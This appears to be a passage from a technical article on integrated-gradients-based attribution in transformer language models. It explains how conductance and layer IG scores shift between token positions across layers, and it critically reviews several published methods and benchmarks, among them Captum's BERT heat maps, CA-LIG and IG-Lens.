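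*Matryoshka Attribution* acknowledges that CPR rewards large circuits and extreme logit differences, and it adds a measure called compactness, the share of examples on which the circuit still prefers the right answer, weighted toward small circuits. For components, the learned mask's compactness averages about 0.47 on the test data, and ten-step IG's averages 0.47 on the validation data. The large advantage in CPR is therefore a poor guide to which method finds the smallest circuit that still gives the right answer.

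### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Matryoshka Attribution* describes the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as covering complete and linear methods, which include layer IG and conductance. Such methods can fail to predict a model's response to local changes, as two functions of one input show. Let $F_1$ rise steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Let $F_2$ rise from 0 to 1.5 halfway along, then fall to 1 at the real input. Completeness forces a score of 1 in both cases, but a small further increase in the input raises $F_1$ and lowers $F_2$.

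Removing single units raises a similar problem, although removal is a large change and the theorem as described concerns local ones. One network might output $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$ and another $(h_1 + h_2)/2$, where both units again go from 0 to 1. Layer IG and conductance give every unit 1/2 in both networks. Removing one unit leaves the first output unchanged and halves the second, so no rule based only on the scores could predict both results.

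Under the theorem, a method can fail but won't necessarily fail on a given language model. Ten-step IG averages 1.30 on the benchmark, compared with about 0.25 for a random order, so its scores do carry information about the trained models tested.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that lack completeness, but lacking it doesn't by itself make a method better. Gradient times difference is not complete, and it has the lowest average in the CPR table. IG-inputs isn't complete either, and at five steps it does no better than conductance. *Matryoshka Attribution* notes that its scores are neither complete nor linear, since only their order matters, but it puts more weight on training that optimises the task directly. That advantage applies to the task in the training objective, so a mask that learns which parts strengthen the right answer still needs separate tests before it can be used to explain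 how the model normally reaches that answer.

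## Do internal layers tell a different story from the input embeddings?

Scores at an inner layer add up to the same total as scores at the input embeddings, as long as both use the same baseline text, but the total divides differently among the token positions. Attention carries information from one position to another, so a position with a small score at the embeddings can hold most of the total a few layers later.

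### The same total at every layer

For a text $x$, a baseline text $x'$ and an output $F$, a position's score after a given layer is the sum of conductance over the coordinates of the residual stream at that position. The text affects the output only through the stream, so the scores after layer 2 and the scores after layer 30 both add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

Layer IG attributions sum to the same total as input IG if each layer's baseline state comes from running the model on the same baseline text. They generally don't if the baseline is a zero vector at every layer. Suppose a network's hidden state is its input plus 1, and the network outputs that hidden state. As the input goes from 0 to 3, the output goes from 1 to 4, so IG at the input gives 3. Layer IG on the hidden state with a zero baseline gives 4. The totals differ only because the zero baseline starts the hidden state at 0, while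 the baseline input gives a hidden state of 1.

### Two tokens and an average

Suppose a text has two tokens whose embeddings are the single numbers 4 and 2, with a baseline of 0 for both. An attention block replaces the state at the last position with the average of the two numbers and leaves the first position unchanged. The model's output is the state at the last position, which is 3.

The output has a slope of 1/2 with respect to each token's embedding, so IG gives the two tokens 2 and 1. After the attention block, the output equals the last position's state, so that state gets 3. The first position's state gets 0 because it no longer affects the output.

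Pairwise conductance, the grid of inputs and hidden units from earlier sections, connects the two results. Here the columns are positions instead of single units:

| Word | Through the first position | Through the last position | IG score of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token (4) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Second token (2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the position after attention | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The last position's 3 consists of 2 from the first token and 1 from the second.

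A hidden state's score therefore applies to its position, not to the word at that position. If the two tokens were 6 and 0, the last position would still score 3 after the attention block, although its token contributed nothing. The same happens with "The secretaries near the cars" and its singular counterpart. At the embeddings, "secretaries" gets the whole change in the logit difference, as the first section showed. After the last layer, "cars" gets all of it, because the model predicts the verb from that position.

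### Only attention moves conductance between positions

MLP blocks and layer normalisation process each position separately, so they don't change a position's total conductance. Only attention can change it, and the change equals the conductance that attention brings in from other positions minus the conductance it carries away to them. In the toy case, the last position starts with 1 and gains 2, while the first starts with 2 and loses 2.

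Layer IG doesn't have this property, because it integrates along a new straight line at every layer. In the earlier example with two tokens and a normalisation step, part of the score shifted from one token to the other although no information had moved between them. The same can happen in a layer IG heat map, so conductance is the better choice for following information through the layers.

Conductance and layer IG agree at both ends of the network. At the embeddings, both equal ordinary IG. After the final layer, both assign the entire attribution to the position used to compute the output, since the gradient at every other position is zero. That position is the last token in a model such as Llama, and the opening [CLS] token in a BERT text classifier.

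In Llama, information only travels to later positions, so a word's score can stay where it is or move to the right, while in BERT the score can move in either direction.

Recovering word scores from a layer requires the whole grid. With the shortcut by Lundstrom and colleagues, computing the grids for all layers takes a total of 260 extra forward passes for a 26-token text with a 10-step path.

### How much do hidden states mix?

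*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimated how much each input token contributes to each of BERT's hidden states and found that attention mixes the tokens strongly from the third layer on. A position's score at those layers may therefore differ substantially from the score of its word. The token at the same position is still generally the largest single contributor to a state, and it can often be recovered from that state even where the other tokens together contribute more.

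*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) seems to suggest the opposite. It analyses the residual stream and normalisation as well as attention, and finds that BERT-like models have a low context-mixing ratio, so other tokens supply only a small part of a token's new state. It interprets this as consistent with the earlier work, on the view that mixing happens gradually.

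An example with invented numbers shows how both findings can be true. Suppose each layer keeps 80% of a token's own state and takes 20% from other tokens, and none of the original word's contribution returns from other positions. The word's share of its own position is then 51% after three layers and 7% after twelve. If 25 other tokens split the remaining 93% evenly, each has less than 4%, so the original word is still the largest contributor. A low mixing ratio in each layer can therefore still leave a position's score only weakly tied to its word after many layers.

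Both measurements estimate what a hidden state contains, without reference to a prediction. An attribution score depends on which part of the state the later layers use, so even a state with little mixing can get its entire score from another word. In the agreement example, the state at "cars" may consist mostly of information about cars. But the part that separates the plural sentence from the singular one came from "secretaries", and that part accounts for the whole score at that position.

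Some methods trace the mixing back to the words. ALTI, which Ferrando and colleagues published in 2022, builds a matrix for each attention block that records how much each token contributes to each of the block's output vectors, then multiplies the matrices across layers. Its successor ALTI-Logit uses these matrices to divide a single logit among the input tokens. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that ALTI-Logit doesn't follow the MLP blocks back to the words. Apart from biases, it splits the logit into

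$$\sum_t R_t + \sum_l M^{(l)} = \mathrm{logit}$$

where $R_t$ is the score of input token $t$ and $M^{(l)}$ is the direct contribution of layer $l$'s MLP block at the position where the model makes its prediction. If an MLP block there turns information from "secretaries" into a preference for "have", that contribution stays with the block. LRP passes everything back, and its scores add up to the logit at every layer, again apart from biases.

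Arras and colleagues tested such methods on 29,000 real sentences by checking how high each one ranks the subject of the verb. They scored each method by averaging one divided by the subject's rank, so 1 means that the subject always comes first. On Llama 3.2 1B, the LRP variant AttnLRP scored 0.81 and ALTI-Logit scored 0.62. On GPT-2 Small, AttnLRP scored 0.63 and ALTI-Logit scored 0.81, and they can't yet explain the reversal. They left out IG because its baseline and number of steps need tuning, and a typical user has no correct answers to tune them with.

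The evaluation scored only input tokens, because it is easy to say which input token is the right answer. The same test would be misleading at a late layer. After the last block, a method that works perfectly assigns all attribution to the position of "cars", which would count as wrong because "secretaries" gets none.

### Captum's heat maps

Captum's BERT tutorial plots every token's conductance score after each of the 12 layers. The question is again "What is important to us?", and the answer starts at the word "to" in the passage. For the start of the answer, the score of "what" grows from layer 1 to layer 9 and fades in the last three layers. Many other tokens have negative or near-zero scores in the first six layers, and "to" gains most in the last two. In the second part of the tutorial, which supplies positions and segments correctly, the score of "what" grows until layer 10 and fades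 in the last two.

The pattern fits the idea that BERT gathers information at the question word and then passes it to the answer, but it comes from only one question, and part of it is built into the model. BERT computes each token's start logit from that token's final state alone. If the explained output were the start logit of "to", the last row of the heat map would therefore show the whole total at "to", for any question and any correct answer. This means the late rise of the answer token is not evidence about how BERT answers questions. The layer where the rise begins is more informative.

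The last row, layer 12, has nonzero scores for tokens other than "to" because the tutorial explains the highest start logit instead of the logit of "to". Another token can score in layer 12 only if its logit was the highest at some point on the path. The first part of the tutorial reports remarkably high scores for "em", the first piece of "empower", in the last three layers. So at some blends of padding and text, BERT would probably have started the answer at "em". The score for "em" reflects BERT's behavior on those blends, not on the real question.

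The tutorial also divides each row by its Euclidean norm, which hides the equal totals and can make a steady score appear to fade. Suppose three tokens score 1, 1 and 1 at one layer, and 1, 4 and −2 at the next. The total is 3 both times, and the first token's score doesn't change, but after the division that score falls from 0.58 to 0.22. The division preserves the order of tokens within a row but makes it unreliable to compare one token's colour across rows. A plot of the raw scores would show whether "what" loses its score in the last layers or whether other tokens gain larger ones.

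Comparing the two plots raises a similar problem. The tutorial notes that the plot for the start of the answer is darker than the plot for the end, and infers that fewer tokens contribute positively to the start. But the plotting code sets no common colour scale, so each plot's colours range from its own lowest score to its highest, and one very high score can darken the rest of a plot.

### Twelve layers of BERT on two question-answering datasets

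Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, compared layers over whole datasets. They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD and on DuoRC, which has longer passages (500 words on average), and applied layer IG at each layer with 50 steps and a zero vector as the baseline. For each passage word, they took the Euclidean norm of its scores and rescaled the norms to sum to 1. They then sorted the five highest-scoring words in each layer into words of the answer, words that also occur in the question, and words within a window of five around the answer.

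The table gives each group's share of the top five, in per cent. The remainder consists of other passage words.

| Layer | SQuAD: answer | SQuAD: question | SQuAD: near the answer | DuoRC: answer | DuoRC: question | DuoRC: near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 | 22.9 | 9.5 | 35.1 | 17.9 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 30.8 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 40.4 | 8.5 | 22.2 |
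| 10 | 34.3 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 43.9 | 5.6 | 15.9 |
| 11 | 34.6 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 44.4 | 6.0 | 33.7 |

Ramnath and colleagues conclude that early layers connect the question with the passage, while later layers concentrate on the answer and its surroundings. The shift from question words to answer words is clear in both datasets, but the growing role of the surrounding words holds only for SQuAD. In DuoRC, the surrounding words' share falls from 27.5% to 15.9% by layer 10 and then doubles in the last layer.

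Information moving between positions could also explain the shift. In layer 11, a high score at "disastrous", an answer word in one example, may come from question words whose information has reached that position. The table shows which positions hold the information BERT uses at each layer, but it can't show that BERT stops using the question.

Ramnath and colleagues' clearest puzzle concerns questions such as "how many", where other numbers in the passage could be mistaken for the answer. The share of these numbers among the top-scoring words rose from 5.6% in layer 0 to 15.5% in layer 11 on SQuAD, and from 12.9% to 22.6% on DuoRC. Yet BERT answered 87% of such questions in SQuAD exactly right. The researchers ask how it can be so accurate if its later layers focus more on confusing words.

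One possible reason is that their formulas explain the probability of the answer, which depends on the logits of all positions. If the passage mentions "four" and "eight" and the answer is "eight", a higher logit for "four" makes "eight" less likely, so "four" gets a large negative score if it is a strong competitor, even in the last layer. The Euclidean norm removes the minus sign, so a number that competes with the answer looks the same as a word that supports it. Computing signed scores for the answer's logit would be a simple way to check this.

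They also measured how much the layers differ from each other, which comes closer than anything else in these studies to a direct test of agreement. For every pair of layers, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of word scores, averaged over 1,000 examples. It is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They did this once with only each layer's top two words and once with those two words removed:

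| Words kept | SQuAD, lowest to highest pair | DuoRC, lowest to highest pair |
|---|---|---|
| Top two only | 0.08 to 0.72 | 0.23 to 0.89 |
| All except the top two | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.28 |

For comparison, two layers that share one of their two top words, with equal weight on each word, have a divergence of 0.5. Some pairs of layers therefore have mostly different top words. Ramnath and colleagues take this as evidence that a layer's few highest scores reflect its function. The contrast between the rows is partly a result of the method, because scores spread over hundreds of words differ less between layers than scores concentrated on two.

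It is also unclear whether layer 0 means the input embeddings here. The text describes scoring the vectors that enter a layer, which for layer 0 would be the embeddings, but the printed algorithm differentiates with respect to the layer's output. The layers also differ because, with a zero baseline, the scores at each layer divide up a different total.

### CA-LIG: layer IG with attention gradients

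In 2026, researchers proposed several ways to combine the layers into one explanation. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, introduce Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (CA-LIG), which computes layer IG at every block and then uses attention to carry the scores back to the words.

For each block $b$, the method sums the layer IG scores at each token and rescales them to get $\hat R^{(b)}$. It also takes the gradient of the predicted class with respect to each head's attention matrix. Their experiments then use

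$$\bar A^{(b)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla A^{(b,h)} \odot \hat R^{(b)} + I$$

where $H$ is the number of heads and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the part of each state that stays in place. The method rescales each row and multiplies the matrices of all blocks to get a single map from words to final states. Positive entries count as support for the class and negative ones as evidence against it.

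These steps break completeness. Layer IG scores add up to a change in the output, but the entries of a product of rescaled matrices don't. Mersha and Kalita call the maps "relevance-conserving" in their introduction, though their comparison table lists only approximate conservation. The formula also uses the slope of an attention weight without the weight itself, so a connection with a weight of 0.001 and a slope of 5 counts for more than one with a weight of 0.9 and a slope of 1, although the model hardly uses the first. If rows stand for the tokens that attend, the last block's matrix has to be on the left, but the printed formula puts it on the right.

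For text, they compared CA-LIG with gradient times input, IG, LRP, attention rollout (which multiplies the attention matrices across layers) and the last layer's attention. They measured how much each method's top words overlapped with words that people had marked as reasons in film reviews. A chart shows CA-LIG consistently ahead of the other methods. A version that uses only the last layer was also ahead of them, so the result doesn't establish that combining the layers helped. Overlap with human reasons measures whether an explanation looks sensible to people, but a model can reach the right label for other reasons.

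The image experiments used two tests on a vision transformer. One restores the highest-scoring patches first to a blurred image, and the other deletes them first from the original. The numbers are areas under the curve of the model's confidence as patches are restored or deleted.

| Method | Restoring patches (higher is better) | Deleting patches (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CA-LIG | 0.617 | 0.215 |
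| LRP with attention gradients | 0.567 | 0.237 |
| IG | 0.473 | 0.346 |
| LRP | 0.448 | 0.437 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.424 | 0.374 |

CA-LIG ranks first on both, but the runner-up also uses attention gradients, and CA-LIG's lead over it is much smaller than its lead over IG. Mersha and Kalita don't report results for layer IG alone, although their formula allows it, so the contribution of layer IG to these results is unknown.

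They base their account of how relevance develops through BERT on one sentence, "This movie was absolutely amazing". The scores are low in layers 1 to 4, reach a first peak at layer 8, dip at layer 10 and are highest at layer 12. They relate this to earlier findings that BERT handles grammar first, then meaning, then the decision. With one baseline text, signed layer IG scores would add up to the same total at all 12 layers, so the rise must come from the rescaling, the attention gradients or a change of baseline.

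The CA-LIG paper also lists as an advantage that the method doesn't give too much weight to BERT's opening [CLS] token. But the classifier reads its answer from that token's final state, so a layer IG score that ends up there is correct. A method that moves the score back to "amazing" measures which word mattered. CA-LIG uses the inner layers to score words in this way. It needs about one forward and one backward pass per layer per step, or 600 of each for 12-layer BERT with 50 steps.

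### LIG: from token to token within one layer

Suzuki and colleagues use their method, LIG, to measure mixing between tokens rather than to explain a prediction. LIG scores how much each token's state before a layer contributes to each token's state after it. For each head, it multiplies the attention share by the MLP share, then adds up the products over the heads.

They checked this split against IG applied to the whole layer at once, on 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English text. For each output token, both versions give a list of shares that add up to 1, and the error is the Euclidean distance between the two lists. The error for the best setting was 0.214, about what you would get by moving 15 percentage points from one token to another.

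The baseline in that setting is the target token's own state, so a token's score for itself is always zero. The setting therefore leaves out how much of itself a token keeps, which is half of the question about mixing. Suzuki and colleagues can fill in the missing score from a zero-baseline run. The smallest distance was 0.784 when they applied the same correction to the whole layer, and 0.769 when the whole layer used a plain zero baseline. They warn against comparing distances between different whole-layer baselines, because the scale also changes. Still, LIG's split has been shown to match the whole layer closely only where the token's own share is missing.

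Switching between the two best MLP baselines tested changed the distance by at most about 0.001, while the choice of attention baseline had a clear effect. All of these comparisons are between versions of LIG and include no other method for measuring mixing, such as ALTI.

Suzuki and colleagues plotted the contributions in all 12 layers for one sentence about a firm's falling income. In the first layer, tokens receive contributions mostly from themselves and their neighbours. Around layer 4, "The firm's drop in net" begins to receive contributions from the distant phrase "a decline of 19%", and in the last layers the contributions spread over the whole sentence. They say they haven't quantified this pattern. It matches the gradual mixing in the older BERT studies, and it would mean that a position's score is tied most closely to its word in the earliest layers.

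### IG-Lens: one prediction split among layers

*IG-Lens* keeps to one position and measures at which depth the probability of the next word arises. It turns each hidden state directly into a probability. Its default version doesn't need gradients, because the integral over each segment equals the difference between the probabilities at the segment's two ends. A layer's score is therefore the probability after it minus the probability after the previous layer on the list.

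The only worked example is the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi" from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has 16 layers. The table shows scores for four of the tokens, and "H" and "anoi" are the two pieces of "Hanoi".

| Token | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Final probability minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 1.000 |
| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 1.000 |
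| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.984 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 1.000 |

The missing part belongs to layer 16, which contributes 0.59 for "anoi". The city name seems to appear late and "capital" early, but layer 12 is the first layer on the list, so its score covers everything from the starting point up to that layer. "Capital" could have been readable at layer 5, and the example supports only the claim that it was readable by layer 12. The scores also change with the choice of layers, as *IG-Lens* acknowledges.

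*IG-Lens* compares its method with others only by their properties, in a table that lists whether each method's attributions add up to the change in probability. It proposes tests against the model's actual behaviour but does not run them. The main test would remove individual layers and check whether the probability falls most for the layer where the method places the word's appearance.

Conductance doesn't add up across layers because each layer's scores already add up to the whole change in output, so adding the scores of 16 layers gives 16 times the change. The table in *IG-Lens* wrongly attributes this to each layer having its own baseline, but conductance uses one baseline input for all layers. Conductance divides the change among the units of a single layer, while *IG-Lens* divides it among layers.

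### How to test whether the rankings agree

None of these IG studies reports a rank correlation between word scores at the embeddings and position scores at later layers. Such a test needs one fixed logit, one baseline text with the same layout as the input, and conductance at every layer from a single path. Using layer IG for the hidden states and plain IG for the words would change the method as well as the layer. The raw signed totals should match at all layers, so comparing them first checks the numerical error. One can then rank the positions by their scores at each layer and correlate that ranking with the one at the embeddings, text by text.

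Two rankings can both be correct even if their correlation is low. In the two-token example, the correct scores are 2 and 1 at the embeddings and 0 and 3 after attention, so the rankings are opposite and the rank correlation is −1. Near the top of the network, almost all positions score about zero, so their order is mostly noise.

Grouping the scores by word instead of by position isn't a better test of whether internal layers differ from the input embeddings. The rows of the grid add up to the input scores at every layer by construction, so the correlation would be 1 whatever the model does. The check is useful for finding bugs in the code.

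The grid does allow a more direct measure of movement, namely the share of the score that is still at its own word's position. With $c_{ij}^{(l)}$ for the conductance of word $i$ through position $j$ after layer $l$, the share is

$$D^{(l)} = \frac{\sum_j |c_{jj}^{(l)}|}{\sum_{i,j} |c_{ij}^{(l)}|}$$

In the toy case, $D^{(l)}$ is 1 at the embeddings and 1/3 after attention, because only the second token's 1 is still in its own column. Reading a layer's heat map as if it showed the input words would be fairly safe where $D^{(l)}$ is close to 1 and misleading where it is small. Plotting $D^{(l)}$ by layer over many texts would show at which depth such a reading becomes misleading in a particular model.

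Word scores and position scores need different tests. Replacing a word in the text with its baseline token tests the word scores. Resetting the hidden state at a position to its value on the baseline text, then running the later layers, tests the position scores. In the toy case, replacing the first word lowers the output by 2, while resetting the first position after attention changes nothing and resetting the last position lowers the output by 3. Each result matches the corresponding scores, but someone who tested the layer's scores by replacing words would wrongly reject them.
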